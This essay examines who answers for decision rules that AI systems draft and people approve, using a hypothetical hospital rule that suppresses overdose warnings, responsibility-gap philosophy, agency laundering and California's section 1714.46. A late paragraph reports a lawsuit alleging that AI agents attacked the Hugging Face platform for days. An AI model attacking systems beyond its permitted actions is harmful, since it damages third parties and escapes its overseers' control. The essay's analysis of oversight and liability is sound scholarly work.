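# Provenance and Liability for Decision Rules Written by AI Systems

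## How an automated system writes decision rules and people approve them

Organisations decide many cases using written rules that a computer applies. An insurer's software pays a claim when the treatment is on a list and the bill is under a limit. A hospital's software shows a warning when a doctor orders too large a dose. Employees have traditionally written such rules by hand. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Heuristic Learning*, trace rule-based medical systems back to MYCIN, an early expert system, and note that many early systems relied on manually entered knowledge, which made them hard to extend and adapt. AI systems now do part of this work by drafting, testing and revising rules, while people set the targets and approve the results.

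The change matters most when a rule causes harm. An injured person, a court or a regulator will want to know where the rule came from (its provenance) and who must answer or pay for the damage (liability). Both are harder to establish when no employee wrote the rule.

### What a decision rule is

A decision rule is an explicit, readable instruction of the form "if these conditions hold, do this", which an organisation applies to many cases. In an example from *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, if an employee works full-time and has more than 12 months of service, then the employee is eligible for parental leave. Anyone can read that rule and propose changing the 12 months to six. Some rules include a probability in the "then" half. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) learned rules of this kind from past decisions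 about donated kidneys in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*.

A language model (an AI system that produces text and code) can decide cases one at a time, or it can write a rule that a computer applies to all of them. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with the screening of start-up founders for investors. Earlier systems put each question to the model separately for each founder. Finding out which of 4,500 founders had grown a company past 200 employees took 4,500 queries, and the same question about the same founder could get different answers on different runs. Mahesh and colleagues had the model write the test once, as a line of program code. One of their rules is true if the founder attended one of the world's top 50 universities and has already taken a company public or sold one. The computer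 then runs that line on every founder without using the model again, and the same founder always gets the same result.

Because of this consistency, a bad rule can harm more people than a single bad decision. It repeats its mistake on every case that meets its conditions until somebody changes it. But the text of the rule stays the same, so an investigator can run it again on the case that went wrong.

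A decision rule also differs from a trained model, which stores what it has learned as a long list of numbers that nobody can read as instructions. Xu and colleagues contrast their method with this "black-box parameter vector". In their system, a language model drafts a set of clinical rules from statistics on patient records and its own medical knowledge. It then makes small edits in response to the patients the rules misclassified. The software keeps every valid version with a written rationale.

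A rule can be readable even if no one has examined the reasons for it. The automatic checks in Xu and colleagues' software test such things as whether the code has correct syntax and loads properly, but they do not establish that the medical rationale is right. A doctor who opens the file can see that a threshold is 65 years and still not know whether 65 is a good choice.

When an AI system writes a decision rule, the model that produces the text is opaque, but the text that decides the cases is transparent. Recital 12 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, draws a related distinction by excluding systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons" from the Act's definition of an AI system. A rule that a language model drafted and a person only approved is hard to describe as "solely" defined by a person.

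### Who takes part

The maintenance layer is the AI system that drafts, tests, revises and retires an organisation's decision rules. The acceptance criteria are the goals, limits and tests that a drafted rule must meet before the organisation can use it. Six parties are involved with the maintenance layer and the acceptance criteria.

| Party | Part in the life of a rule |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the AI model inside the maintenance layer |
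| Vendor | Supplies the maintenance layer, often on top of another company's model |
| Deployer | Applies the rules to people's cases |
| Criteria-setters | Set the acceptance criteria and approve the rules that meet them |
| Front-line user | Works with what the rule produces, as a doctor or claims handler does |
| Affected person | Has a case that the rule decides or influences |

One organisation can have several of these roles. A company that trains its own model and sells a maintenance layer built on it is both model developer and vendor, and a hospital that builds its own tools may be both vendor and deployer.

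The AI Act divides roles in a similar way. Article 3 defines a provider, broadly, as the person or body that develops an AI system. The Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, also lists a "downstream provider" in its table of terms drawn from the Act. A downstream provider builds an AI model into a system, whether the model is its own or comes from another company under contract, and so closely matches the vendor. The same table counts providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors as "operators". Criteria-setters are not listed separately among them, presumably because they usually work for the deployer.

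In hospitals, a standing committee often sets the criteria. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes one institution where a subcommittee on clinical decision support governs all requests for new interruptive alerts, which break into a clinician's work. By custom, whoever proposed an alert had to report back on its value and effects within three months. The subcommittee has since added dashboards to track the alerts for longer.

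### From complaint to rule in Agent Gym

*Agent Gym* (Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, August 2026), a paper by five Google Cloud employees, describes the whole process in unusual detail. It presents software that wraps around an existing AI agent and corrects the agent's output. An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task of many steps. The paper's demonstration agent processes invoices by sorting the documents, extracting the figures, running four rounds of checks and producing a decision.

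Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues start from the problem that the agent's behaviour stays fixed after launch while the business's rules keep changing. Usually, a business expert describes a fault, an engineer interprets the description and changes the code, and the expert checks the result. They call this process slow and lossy. Agent Gym removes the engineer from it and lets the expert work directly with a language model.

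The expert opens a case, looks at what the agent did and types a complaint in ordinary words. In an invented example, the complaint might be that the agent rejected an invoice because a work authorisation form was missing, though this supplier never has to send one. A language model then drafts the conditions of a new rule, using the complaint, the case data, the existing rules and the "rules book", a plain-language document that sets out how the business handles invoices. The model is instructed to make the conditions narrow enough to match only the intended cases and general enough to cover similar ones in future.

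The conditions use a fixed set of 21 operators, such as "equals", "contains" and "is on this list", and a rule applies only when all its conditions hold. No language model takes part in the matching, so anyone can reproduce the result. The "then" half can be less strictly defined. Some rules put a known value into a field, and those are decision rules throughout. Others call a language model to work out the right values or to finish a process that the agent stopped too early. The text of those rules specifies when the system will intervene but not what it will do.

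Before the expert sees the draft, a program checks it in three ways. The schema check verifies that the rule has the required structure. The target-match check runs the conditions on the case that prompted the complaint; if the rule misses that case, the language model broadens the conditions. The last check runs the conditions on a sample of existing cases to find others that the rule would catch, called collateral matches in the paper. If it finds any, the language model adds narrowing conditions, such as a supplier's name, a range of amounts or a category of service.

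This cycle runs up to three times. Program code enforces it, so the language model cannot skip it the way it might skip an instruction in a prompt. If collateral matches remain after the third attempt, the rule still goes to the expert, with a warning attached. What happens to the rule then depends on how seriously the expert takes the warning.

The expert can approve the rule or ask for changes, and each changed version goes back through the checks. No rule takes effect without explicit approval. Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues add that organisations should control who can approve, and that in some cases an administrator or senior manager should give a second approval. Changes to the rules book itself need the agreement of several parties.

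After approval, the software checks the new rule for conflicts with existing rules, backs up the whole rule base and stores the rule with metadata that record who approved it, when, which cases it was for and which section of the rules book it relates to. Staff can switch off any rule without deleting it. The paper lists no metadata entry for the model that drafted the conditions, though the software also logs each session.

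The checks establish that a rule is well formed, that it catches the case somebody complained about and that it catches few or no others in a sample. This is less than Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues claim when they write that the cycle "guarantees rule correctness before human approval". None of the checks tests whether the complaint was justified, so a rule based on an expert's misunderstanding of the business's policy can pass all three. Cases outside the sample go unexamined. The last check is also in some tension with the aim of covering similar future cases, because the paper counts any other matching case as collateral, including, it seems, one with the same fault. Repeated narrowing could leave a rule that fits little beyond the original complaint.

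There is little evidence so far of how well the process works. The paper demonstrates it only on invoices, with a suite of tests for the software's components. It does not measure outcomes at scale, so there is no figure for how many approved rules later proved wrong or how much money they misdirected. The current version also does not track how individual rules perform and has no policy for retiring old ones. An organisation that adopted it as it stands would have a good record of who approved each rule, but would not be alerted automatically if a rule performed badly.

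Human involvement varies in other systems. Mahesh and colleagues generate 30 candidate rules per round and keep those that pass statistical thresholds, typically 60–70%, without a person approving each one. In *RuleChef* (2026), which builds rules for extracting information from text, a language model revises the rules after a program has grouped their failures, and the organisation can choose to have experts review the results. AWS shows its customers a screen headed "Review policy changes", with a button to accept them. The AWS rules check other AI systems' answers against a company's policy, so they affect people less directly.

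In June 2026, AWS announced a new workflow in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*. A customer who has written tests for a policy can start an automatic run that works out what changes the policy needs to pass them. The person who wrote the tests may then have shaped the rules more than the person who starts the run.

### A hospital example

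Hospitals have a strong reason to want help with the rules that trigger their software's alerts, because the alerts interrupt doctors, who override most of them. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, put the usual acceptance rate below 10% and warn that clinicians become numb even to the alerts that matter.

Liu and colleagues trained models on nearly three million alert firings from 2019 and 2020 at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The models predicted which alerts clinicians would accept, and the researchers extracted if-then patterns from them. Each pattern became a suggestion of the form "Do not fire when…". The process used older machine-learning methods rather than a language model, and people still decided what to change. Of 1,727 suggestions that passed the statistical filters,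 76 wholly or partly matched changes that the hospital's staff had already made, and clinicians judged another 20 to be correct. Together these 96 would have removed 9.3% of all firings. A typical good suggestion was to stop pregnancy warnings about certain painkillers when the patient was on the postpartum ward.

Some suggestions were wrong. One would have switched off a critical alert about suicide risk for clinicians whose main department was a psychiatric consultation service. Those clinicians did seldom accept the alert, but the reviewers rejected the suggestion because a clinician's department has no bearing on whether the patient is in danger. They thought the pattern might call for retraining the clinicians. Another suggestion, to drop an opioid-overdose alert at prescription refills, went to the decision-support committee several times and drew mixed opinions. The hospital kept the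 alert because of a Tennessee law on prescribing the antidote. Methods of this kind detect which alerts clinicians ignore, which is only a rough guide to which alerts are safe to remove. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) similarly notes that machine learning from user responses may perpetuate poor clinical decisions.

The following case is hypothetical. It goes one step beyond Vanderbilt by letting the AI system write the changes itself.

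A private hospital group uses software that warns doctors of dangerous doses. The doctors complain of too many warnings. A committee of the group sets two acceptance criteria for a revised set of rules: 30% fewer warnings, and no missed serious overdose when the software replays 3,000 past cases. The group has bought a maintenance layer from a vendor, which built it on another company's model. The maintenance layer drafts 40 changes. The change numbered 27 reads:

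> If this warning is due to appear, and the patient's last kidney test was normal, do not show it.

All 40 changes pass the replay, and the committee approves them in 20 minutes. Later, a doctor orders a drug for a patient whose kidneys have failed since the last test. That test was normal, so Rule 27 suppresses the warning. The patient receives an overdose and is injured.

Rule 27 has a sensible basis, because the kidneys clear many drugs from the body and a normal test is a fair reason to expect that they will do so. But the rule doesn't limit how old the test can be. *Effects of inpatient creatinine testing frequency on acute kidney injury identification* (Oliveira, Duarte-Ramos and colleagues, 2024) gives an idea of how often that could matter. The study covered 17,269 adult admissions to one Portuguese hospital between 2018 and 2020, excluding patients who arrived with clearly impaired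 kidneys. Among stays longer than 48 hours, 46.8% had a gap of more than 48 hours without a test for creatinine, a waste product whose level in the blood is the usual measure of kidney function.

In 728 admissions, creatinine rose far enough to count as acute kidney injury under one standard definition, but the tests were too far apart to meet its time limit. In 87.9% of these admissions, the patient had a prescription for a drug whose dose needs adjusting when kidney function falls. The hospital's records did not show whether anyone had adjusted the doses, so the study counts patients at risk rather than overdoses.

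Even a recent creatinine test can mislead, because creatinine can lag behind an abrupt change in kidney function (Amirzadeh, Sahraei and Ahmadi, 2026, *Renal Dose-Adjustment Concordance in Critically Ill Patients with AKI and CKD*). Two patients with the same estimated kidney function may clear a drug at different rates if one is getting worse and the other is recovering.

Since Rule 27 passed the replay, the 3,000 cases cannot have included a serious overdose that it would have hidden. The maintenance layer wrote the rule using a model that the vendor had not trained. The replay tested it against criteria that the committee had chosen before the rule existed. The committee then approved it as one of 40, and the hospital group applied it on a ward where the doctor saw no warning and had no way of knowing that one was missing. Writing, testing, approving and using the rule were separate acts,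 so which one carries responsibility for the injury?

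## Whether anyone is responsible for a rule that no person wrote

Some philosophers would say that perhaps none of them does. They call a harm a "responsibility gap" when no person seems to meet the conditions of responsibility for it. The term comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which begins with how people usually assign responsibility for machines. The operator is responsible for a machine that works as its manufacturer specified, because the operator could learn from the manual what to expect. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible instead. This arrangement doesn't fit machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, which costs the business a lot of money. The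 manufacturer could not have predicted that, since the lift had by then changed its own settings.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to war. In his example, an aircraft directed by an AI system deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. The machine chose the target. The programmers could not have predicted that choice, and the officer who sent the aircraft did not make it. But Sparrow thinks the machine cannot be blamed unless it can suffer, because only then can it properly be punished.

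Put together and applied to a decision rule, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if that person had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. No person controlled or could have foreseen what the AI system wrote.
3. The AI system cannot be responsible either.
4. So nobody is responsible.

Sparrow concludes from this argument that using such weapons would be unethical. Matthias thinks that giving up learning machines is unrealistic, so moral practice and legislation will have to deal with the responsibility gap. Neither uses the argument to excuse whoever deploys the machine.

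### Blame, explanation and payment

"Responsible" can mean several things, which makes the argument harder to assess. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham borrow an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A ship's captain gets drunk and wrecks the ship. A court convicts the captain of criminal negligence. The captain's employer has to pay for the loss of life and property, even though the captain is to blame and the employer may have done nothing wrong.

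Rubel and his co-authors add a duty to explain. On their view, being morally responsible for something means that others can fairly demand reasons for it from you. The patient whom Rule 27 harmed might want someone to blame, someone to explain and someone to pay for the injury, and these could be different people.

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it may be. Even if the argument succeeds for blame and no member of the hospital's committee deserves any, a legislature could still make the hospital group pay, because strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. The group could also owe the patient an explanation of how the warning disappeared.

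### Responsibility without control

People often answer for things they did not control, sometimes because of a role. A captain has to anticipate bad weather, and parents have to anticipate their children's needs. A hospital committee that governs alerts similarly has to anticipate what happens when an alert does not appear. A role is not enough for blame, though. Rubel and colleagues also require that the person's conduct helped cause the outcome and that the person had access to the relevant information.

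An employer normally has to pay when an employee's carelessness at work injures someone, even if no manager could have prevented it. *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens) proposes a similar arrangement for military robots, called "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for the robots' actions.

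Sparrow's worry about fairness applies to this proposal, because an officer who signs the blank cheque may later be punished for a machine's decision. Writers on automation use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The worry is much weaker when the consequence is paying compensation rather than being punished. A hospital group can insure against paying for injuries and include the premium in the cost of using the maintenance layer. So the claim that responsibility requires control is plausible for blame, but it poorly describes who has to pay.

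### What the committee could have foreseen

Hart's captain may have been too drunk to steer when the ship reached the rocks, but we still blame the captain because we trace the wreck to the earlier decision to drink. Similarly, one can trace the patient's injury to the hospital group's decision to let an AI system write its rules.

Sparrow accepts part of this. If a manufacturer discloses that a weapon may hit the wrong target, he thinks responsibility passes to those who send it into battle despite the warning. He compares existing weapons to long-range artillery, where the officer who gives the order to fire accepts the risk of stray shells. He thinks the comparison fails only once machines really choose their own targets. Rule 27 does not choose in this sense, because its text was fixed when the committee approved it.

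Tracing does need some foresight at the earlier moment. Matthias would object that a general expectation of error isn't enough. In a footnote, he dismisses statistical predictions, such as that 97% of lifts perform close to their best, as no answer to the question of responsibility. But the committee's own acceptance criteria ruled out missed overdoses, so it had foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, though not that an out-of-date kidney test would lead to it.

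It could also have read the rule. Matthias himself separates systems that store knowledge as explicit symbols from neural networks, whose contents nobody can read directly. He writes that the symbols "can be inspected at any time" and corrected. He worries most about loss of control over networks that keep learning in use and programs written by other programs. In the latter case, he argues, the designer "creates a machine that programs itself" and cannot check the code for errors.

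A maintenance layer is hard to place in this classification because a neural network writes the rules, but the rules themselves are explicit and symbolic. The committee could not inspect the model's reasons for leaving out a time limit, but a pharmacist who read Rule 27 carefully could have asked how old the test might be.

A defender of the gap can reply that reading the rules is harder than this suggests. Rule 27 was one of 40 changes, which form 780 pairs, and any pair might interact. Suppose another change had hidden a reminder to repeat overdue kidney tests. Either change alone might be safe because the other warning would still appear, but the two together might be dangerous. A rule base of 500 rules has 124,750 pairs, not counting groups of three. Omissions are also harder to spot than mistakes in the text. Everything in Rule 27 makes sense, and the fault is a missing condition.

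One of Matthias's examples is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. If an expert could check every diagnosis, he says, nobody would need the machine. Likewise, an organisation that studied every drafted rule as closely as if it were writing the rule itself might save little by using a maintenance layer.

This is the best argument for the responsibility gap, and it is persuasive for very large rule bases. A committee member who misses an interaction among hundreds of rules may deserve no blame. But reviewing a rule takes less work than reviewing the decisions made under it, since an expert reads it once and it then applies to thousands of patients. The committee also controlled the size of the batch and could have taken the changes five at a time or refused a set it could not follow. Sparrow expects armies to drop human approval because combat will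 become too fast for it, but nothing in the hospital required a decision in 20 minutes. The argument also fits Rule 27 badly, because that rule's fault was visible in a single line and did not depend on the other 39.

### Making the machine answer for itself

The remaining way to close the gap is to hold the machine responsible. Sparrow's objection concerns punishment, so it doesn't rule out a machine that only pays compensation. In *From coder to creator*, Matthias (2009) later proposed five criteria for a purely legal responsibility of machines that avoids questions about whether they have minds.

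The European Parliament took up a similar idea in February 2017, when it asked the European Commission to consider, among other options, a special legal status for robots in the long run. The most sophisticated autonomous robots would become "electronic persons", responsible for compensating for any damage they caused. Companies were the obvious precedent, since the law already treats them as persons that can own property and pay damages.

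In an open letter of April 2018, more than 150 experts in AI, law and ethics opposed the plan to give robots legal personality. They argued that it overestimated the abilities of even the most advanced robots, and that human beings represent and direct existing legal persons such as companies. Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, likewise writes that the acts of existing legal persons "are in fact decided by human minds". The Commission did not pursue the idea. In October 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they do nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them.

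Another difficulty is that an electronic person could pay only what somebody had put into its account or insured it for. If its owner contributed little, the injured person would get little, and the owner could disclaim the rest. Making the owner liable would be simpler than having the owner contribute enough. With Rule 27, it is also unclear whether the electronic person would be the model, the maintenance layer or the rule. Three different organisations have some claim to own or control them.

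Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that legal personhood for AI systems is unnecessary. They separate an AI system's legal status from attribution, which is how the law assigns its conduct to somebody. A court could treat the system's conduct as legally significant and attribute it to a company or an individual without recognising the system as a legal person. In their view, this achieves the practical purpose of personhood.

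### Agency laundering

The responsibility gap can also be convenient for an organisation that would rather not answer for its decisions. Rubel and colleagues use the term "agency laundering" for cases where a person or organisation mixes its own decision with the workings of some process, so that the process seems to be what people should question. The term is an analogy with money laundering, in which illegal cash is mixed into the takings of a lawful business.

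Their main illustration is the head of a university department who has the power to abolish a subject and wants to do so without angering its supporters. She appoints a committee whose members she knows are hostile to it. When the supporters complain, she replies that the committee made the decision.

The definition has five conditions. The person is morally responsible for some matter. She gives something else (a process, a person or an organisation) a part in causing what happens. She presents it as having some reassuring quality, such as neutrality or reliability. This obscures her own part in causing the result. Because of that, she fails to account properly for the result. The last condition separates laundering from honest delegation. If the head of department had appointed the committee out of a commitment to shared decisions, she would owe her colleagues an account only of why she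 appointed it, even if she knew how it would vote.

Rubel and colleagues apply the definition to Facebook. In 2017 ProPublica found that it could target advertisements at users in a category labelled "Jew hater", and that Facebook's system suggested further categories to enlarge the audience. Facebook explained that algorithms had built the categories from what users typed into their profiles. Rubel and colleagues judge this to be laundering, because the explanation drew attention to the algorithms and away from Facebook's decision to sell such advertising with so little human supervision. They do not judge it to be laundering when Uber's app reminds drivers how close they are to an earnings goal, because Uber had openly described these messages as a way of keeping drivers at work and so had not hidden its own role.

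Whether the hospital group launders its agency therefore depends on what it does after the injury. It would be laundering its agency if it told the patient only that a validated system had generated the rule. A proper account would explain why the committee wanted fewer warnings, how it chose the past cases for the replay, and why it approved the changes so quickly. On Rubel and colleagues' view, the group could launder its agency even if each of those choices was reasonable, because the wrong is avoiding the explanation.

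Laundering and a true gap can look alike to the injured person, who is told in both cases that no human made the decision. That is a fair answer if the gap is real, but in laundering somebody is responsible and has made their responsibility harder to see. Matthias later said in an interview with The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

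### Whether software can be a legal agent

In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. The principal is often liable for what the agent does. If software could be an agent in this sense, the hospital group might be liable for what the maintenance layer does, as it would be for an employee's actions.

According to the commentary in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law that the American Law Institute published in 2006, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent and is, at present, an instrument of the person who uses it. The commentary adds that if the program malfunctions unexpectedly, the user's legal position is the same as with any other faulty instrument. *Machines Without Principals*, an article on liability for AI, likewise describes existing machines as agents or instruments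 of people and companies, but allows that fully autonomous ones may be quite different. A company that supplies software can be an agent, however. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over automated hiring, the employers' alleged agent was the vendor, not its program.

Treating software as an instrument prevents its user from blaming it as though it were a separate person, but it may also leave some injured people worse off. If a pharmacist employed by the hospital group had carelessly written Rule 27, the group would normally be liable for that carelessness. Because an instrument cannot be careless, the patient would have to show that some person had been careless in making, choosing or using it, or find another ground for liability.

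Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, want to prevent this kind of result. They agree that AI programs lack human intentions and are not themselves the responsible actors. But they propose treating the programs as if they were agents that create risks, and judging them by objective standards, which do not depend on what anybody was thinking. Depending on the activity, the standard might be reasonable care, strict liability or the very high level of care that a trustee owes, and the people and organisations that use the program would have to meet it. They argue that, in general, nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

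Ayres and Balkin's proposal leaves some uncertainty about Rule 27. The principle just described suggests comparing the rule with what a careful pharmacist would have written. Yet when they discuss false statements by language models, they compare the model with a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, and ask whether its designers took reasonable care. On that approach, a careless omission in the rule would not be enough to establish liability, and the patient would still need to identify a person who failed to take reasonable care.

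They also suggest that the law could presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. A related provision in a Rhode Island bill, *H 8052* (2026), would bar a defendant from arguing that AI systems cannot have mental states.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, better known by its bill number, AB 316, addresses one part of the problem and has been in force since January 2026. Under it, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

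The Legislature acted before the defence had become a serious obstacle. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, found no defendant who had used the defence successfully. Its one example of an attempt came from Canada. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount and argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees.

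Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill because they feared that courts would read it as excluding any evidence about an AI system, even evidence about causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. The final text addresses this objection almost word for word. It lets a defendant raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability, and present evidence of the comparative fault of any other person or entity. In *Risks Not Assumed*, Chamberlain (2026) argues against one defence that commentators have suggested for AI developers, which is that the injured person accepted the risk. That defence would make little sense against a patient who had never heard of Rule 27.

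The section also does not reduce what the plaintiff has to prove. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, made this point to the Senate committee and added that the state should create a fuller system of liability for AI, but that this bill did not.

The difficult cases will concern foreseeability. Defendants in California can no longer argue that the AI acted by itself, but they can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do, and a lawyer can recast much of the first argument as the second. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US negligence law, predicts that developers will claim a harm was unforeseeable because the exact chain of events was new, complex or obscure, and argues that accepting this would put responsibility in the wrong place. If courts readily accept such claims, section 1714.46 will change little.

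No published ruling appears to have applied section 1714.46 so far. The nearest test of its underlying idea is California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models attacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face for about two and a half days in July. It dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", given how OpenAI had chosen to test the models. The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Section 1714.46 creates no claim of its own and would matter only if OpenAI blamed the agents' autonomy.

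Suppose the hospital group is in California and the patient sues. The software that applies Rule 27 may not count as AI, because the section covers systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs, and this software only follows a fixed instruction. The maintenance layer does count, and the patient can allege that it caused the injury by writing the rule. The model developer and the vendor developed all or part of the maintenance layer, and the hospital group used it, so none of them may defend itself by saying that the layer wrote Rule 27 on its own.

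The hospital group could still argue that doctors override most alerts, so the doctor might well have dismissed the warning had it appeared, and that the doctor should have checked the date of the kidney test. It would have more trouble claiming that nobody could have foreseen an out-of-date test, given the gaps between tests that the Portuguese study found. The model developer could say that it supplied a general-purpose model and knew nothing about the hospital's alerts. The vendor could say that its product only drafted the changes and that a committee of the hospital group approved every one.

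## What makes an approval more than a signature

The vendor's argument is only as strong as the approval it relies on. The committee spent 20 minutes on 40 changes, an average of 30 seconds each. Its signature proves that the members let Rule 27 through, but not that any of them judged it. Signature rules for regulated records would also require their names and the time of signing, but those wouldn't prove that anyone judged the rule either.

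### Four conditions

An approval is meaningful if the people who give it have the authority to refuse, information about the rule and its tests, the competence to judge that information, and enough time to do so. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026), a paper on filters for language model output, advises policymakers that accountable people should have the information, time and authority to challenge outcomes, revise policies or suspend a system's use, and it rejects "a token human-in-the-loop" as oversight. Competence is needed too, because someone with plenty of time and data may still not know that a kidney can fail within days.

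The hospital committee had the authority to refuse any of the 40 changes, and none would have taken effect without its approval. Refusal may still have been awkward. If the batch only just achieved the 30% cut in warnings, a member who objected to Rule 27 would have put the target at risk.

The members knew that every change had passed the replay of 3,000 past cases, but they lacked two facts they needed to judge Rule 27: how many warnings it had hidden in those cases and how old the kidney tests were. If every test was less than a day old, passing the replay was no evidence of how the rule would handle a test from last month. The maintenance layer could probably have produced these figures in seconds if someone had asked for them.

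The committee's competence depends on who sat on it. At Vanderbilt, the reviewers rejected the suggestion to switch off a suicide-risk alert because they understood why its statistical pattern was misleading. Rule 27 needed review by a pharmacist or kidney specialist, because a committee of managers and software staff could have read its 19 words without noticing the missing time limit.

Thirty seconds is long enough to read Rule 27 but hardly long enough to ask a question about it and get an answer. At ten minutes a rule, the 40 changes would have taken six hours and 40 minutes, which is not much for rules that will apply to thousands of patients. Alternatively, four committee members could have taken ten rules each and spent two minutes on each rule in the same meeting, though only one person would have read each rule.

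The conditions depend on one another. A committee that saw only the words "40 of 40 passed" would have gained little from having a whole day, and a kidney specialist with the full table could not have studied it in half a minute.

### How well people catch errors

Even reviewers who meet all four conditions miss things. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch gauges in a simulated flight task. Some had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. The doctor in the Rule 27 case was in a similar position, because a doctor used to warnings may take their absence as a sign that the dose is safe.

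Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, used such findings to criticize public policy in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that relied on people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight required. Part of his evidence came from his experiments with Yiling Chen, in which members of the public used a risk score to predict how criminal defendants would behave before trial. The participants could not reliably tell when the score was accurate. Green also objected that oversight policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to front-line staff. He proposed requiring agencies first to justify using an algorithm at all, and then to produce evidence that their form of oversight works.

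Those experiments predate today's language models, but the problem persists with newer systems. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors, all trained in the use of AI, to diagnose six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered suggestions. No group worked without AI, so some of the difference may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. Still, the training did not enable the doctors to filter out the errors.

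People who approve AI-written rules also face a growing number of them, and the best evidence on volume comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of accepted code changes per engineer. The company reached that goal ten months later, when about 90% of proposed changes carried its label for AI-written work.

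The number of proposed changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times, so the number of changes per reviewer about doubled. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that a person commented on fell from 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about 50%. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. AI review programs took over much of the rest, with their coverage rising from about 19% of changes to 84%.

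Yet the share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues read the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They warn that reversals miss many defects and that the company may have used AI for its safer changes, so the result does not establish that much of the earlier human review was unnecessary or that the automated reviewers were good enough to replace it. The study also compares one company with itself over time, with no random assignment.

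This result also shouldn't reassure us about decision rules, because their faults can go unnoticed. Faulty software often crashes or annoys somebody, who then has it reversed. Rule 27 caused no visible fault. The warning didn't appear, and the hospital group would have had no reason to withdraw the rule until a patient came to harm and somebody traced the cause.

In the study, when people did review AI-written changes after the target came in, those changes drew about 9% more human comments than comparable other changes and took about 20% longer to get from first review to acceptance. Reviewers were still paying attention to AI-written work, but they had too much of it. He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside targets for output, and to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review. The hospital committee could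 have done the same by letting changes to a warning's wording through without review and spending its time on changes that hide a warning.

### Cigna's batch denials

The dispute over the US health insurer Cigna shows how a court may treat very quick approvals. Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system checks whether a patient's diagnosis is on a list of those that Cigna thinks justify the billed test or treatment. If it isn't, the system marks the claim for denial, and a Cigna medical director, who is a doctor, signs the denial. Each entry on the list is a decision rule, though people wrote it rather than an AI system.

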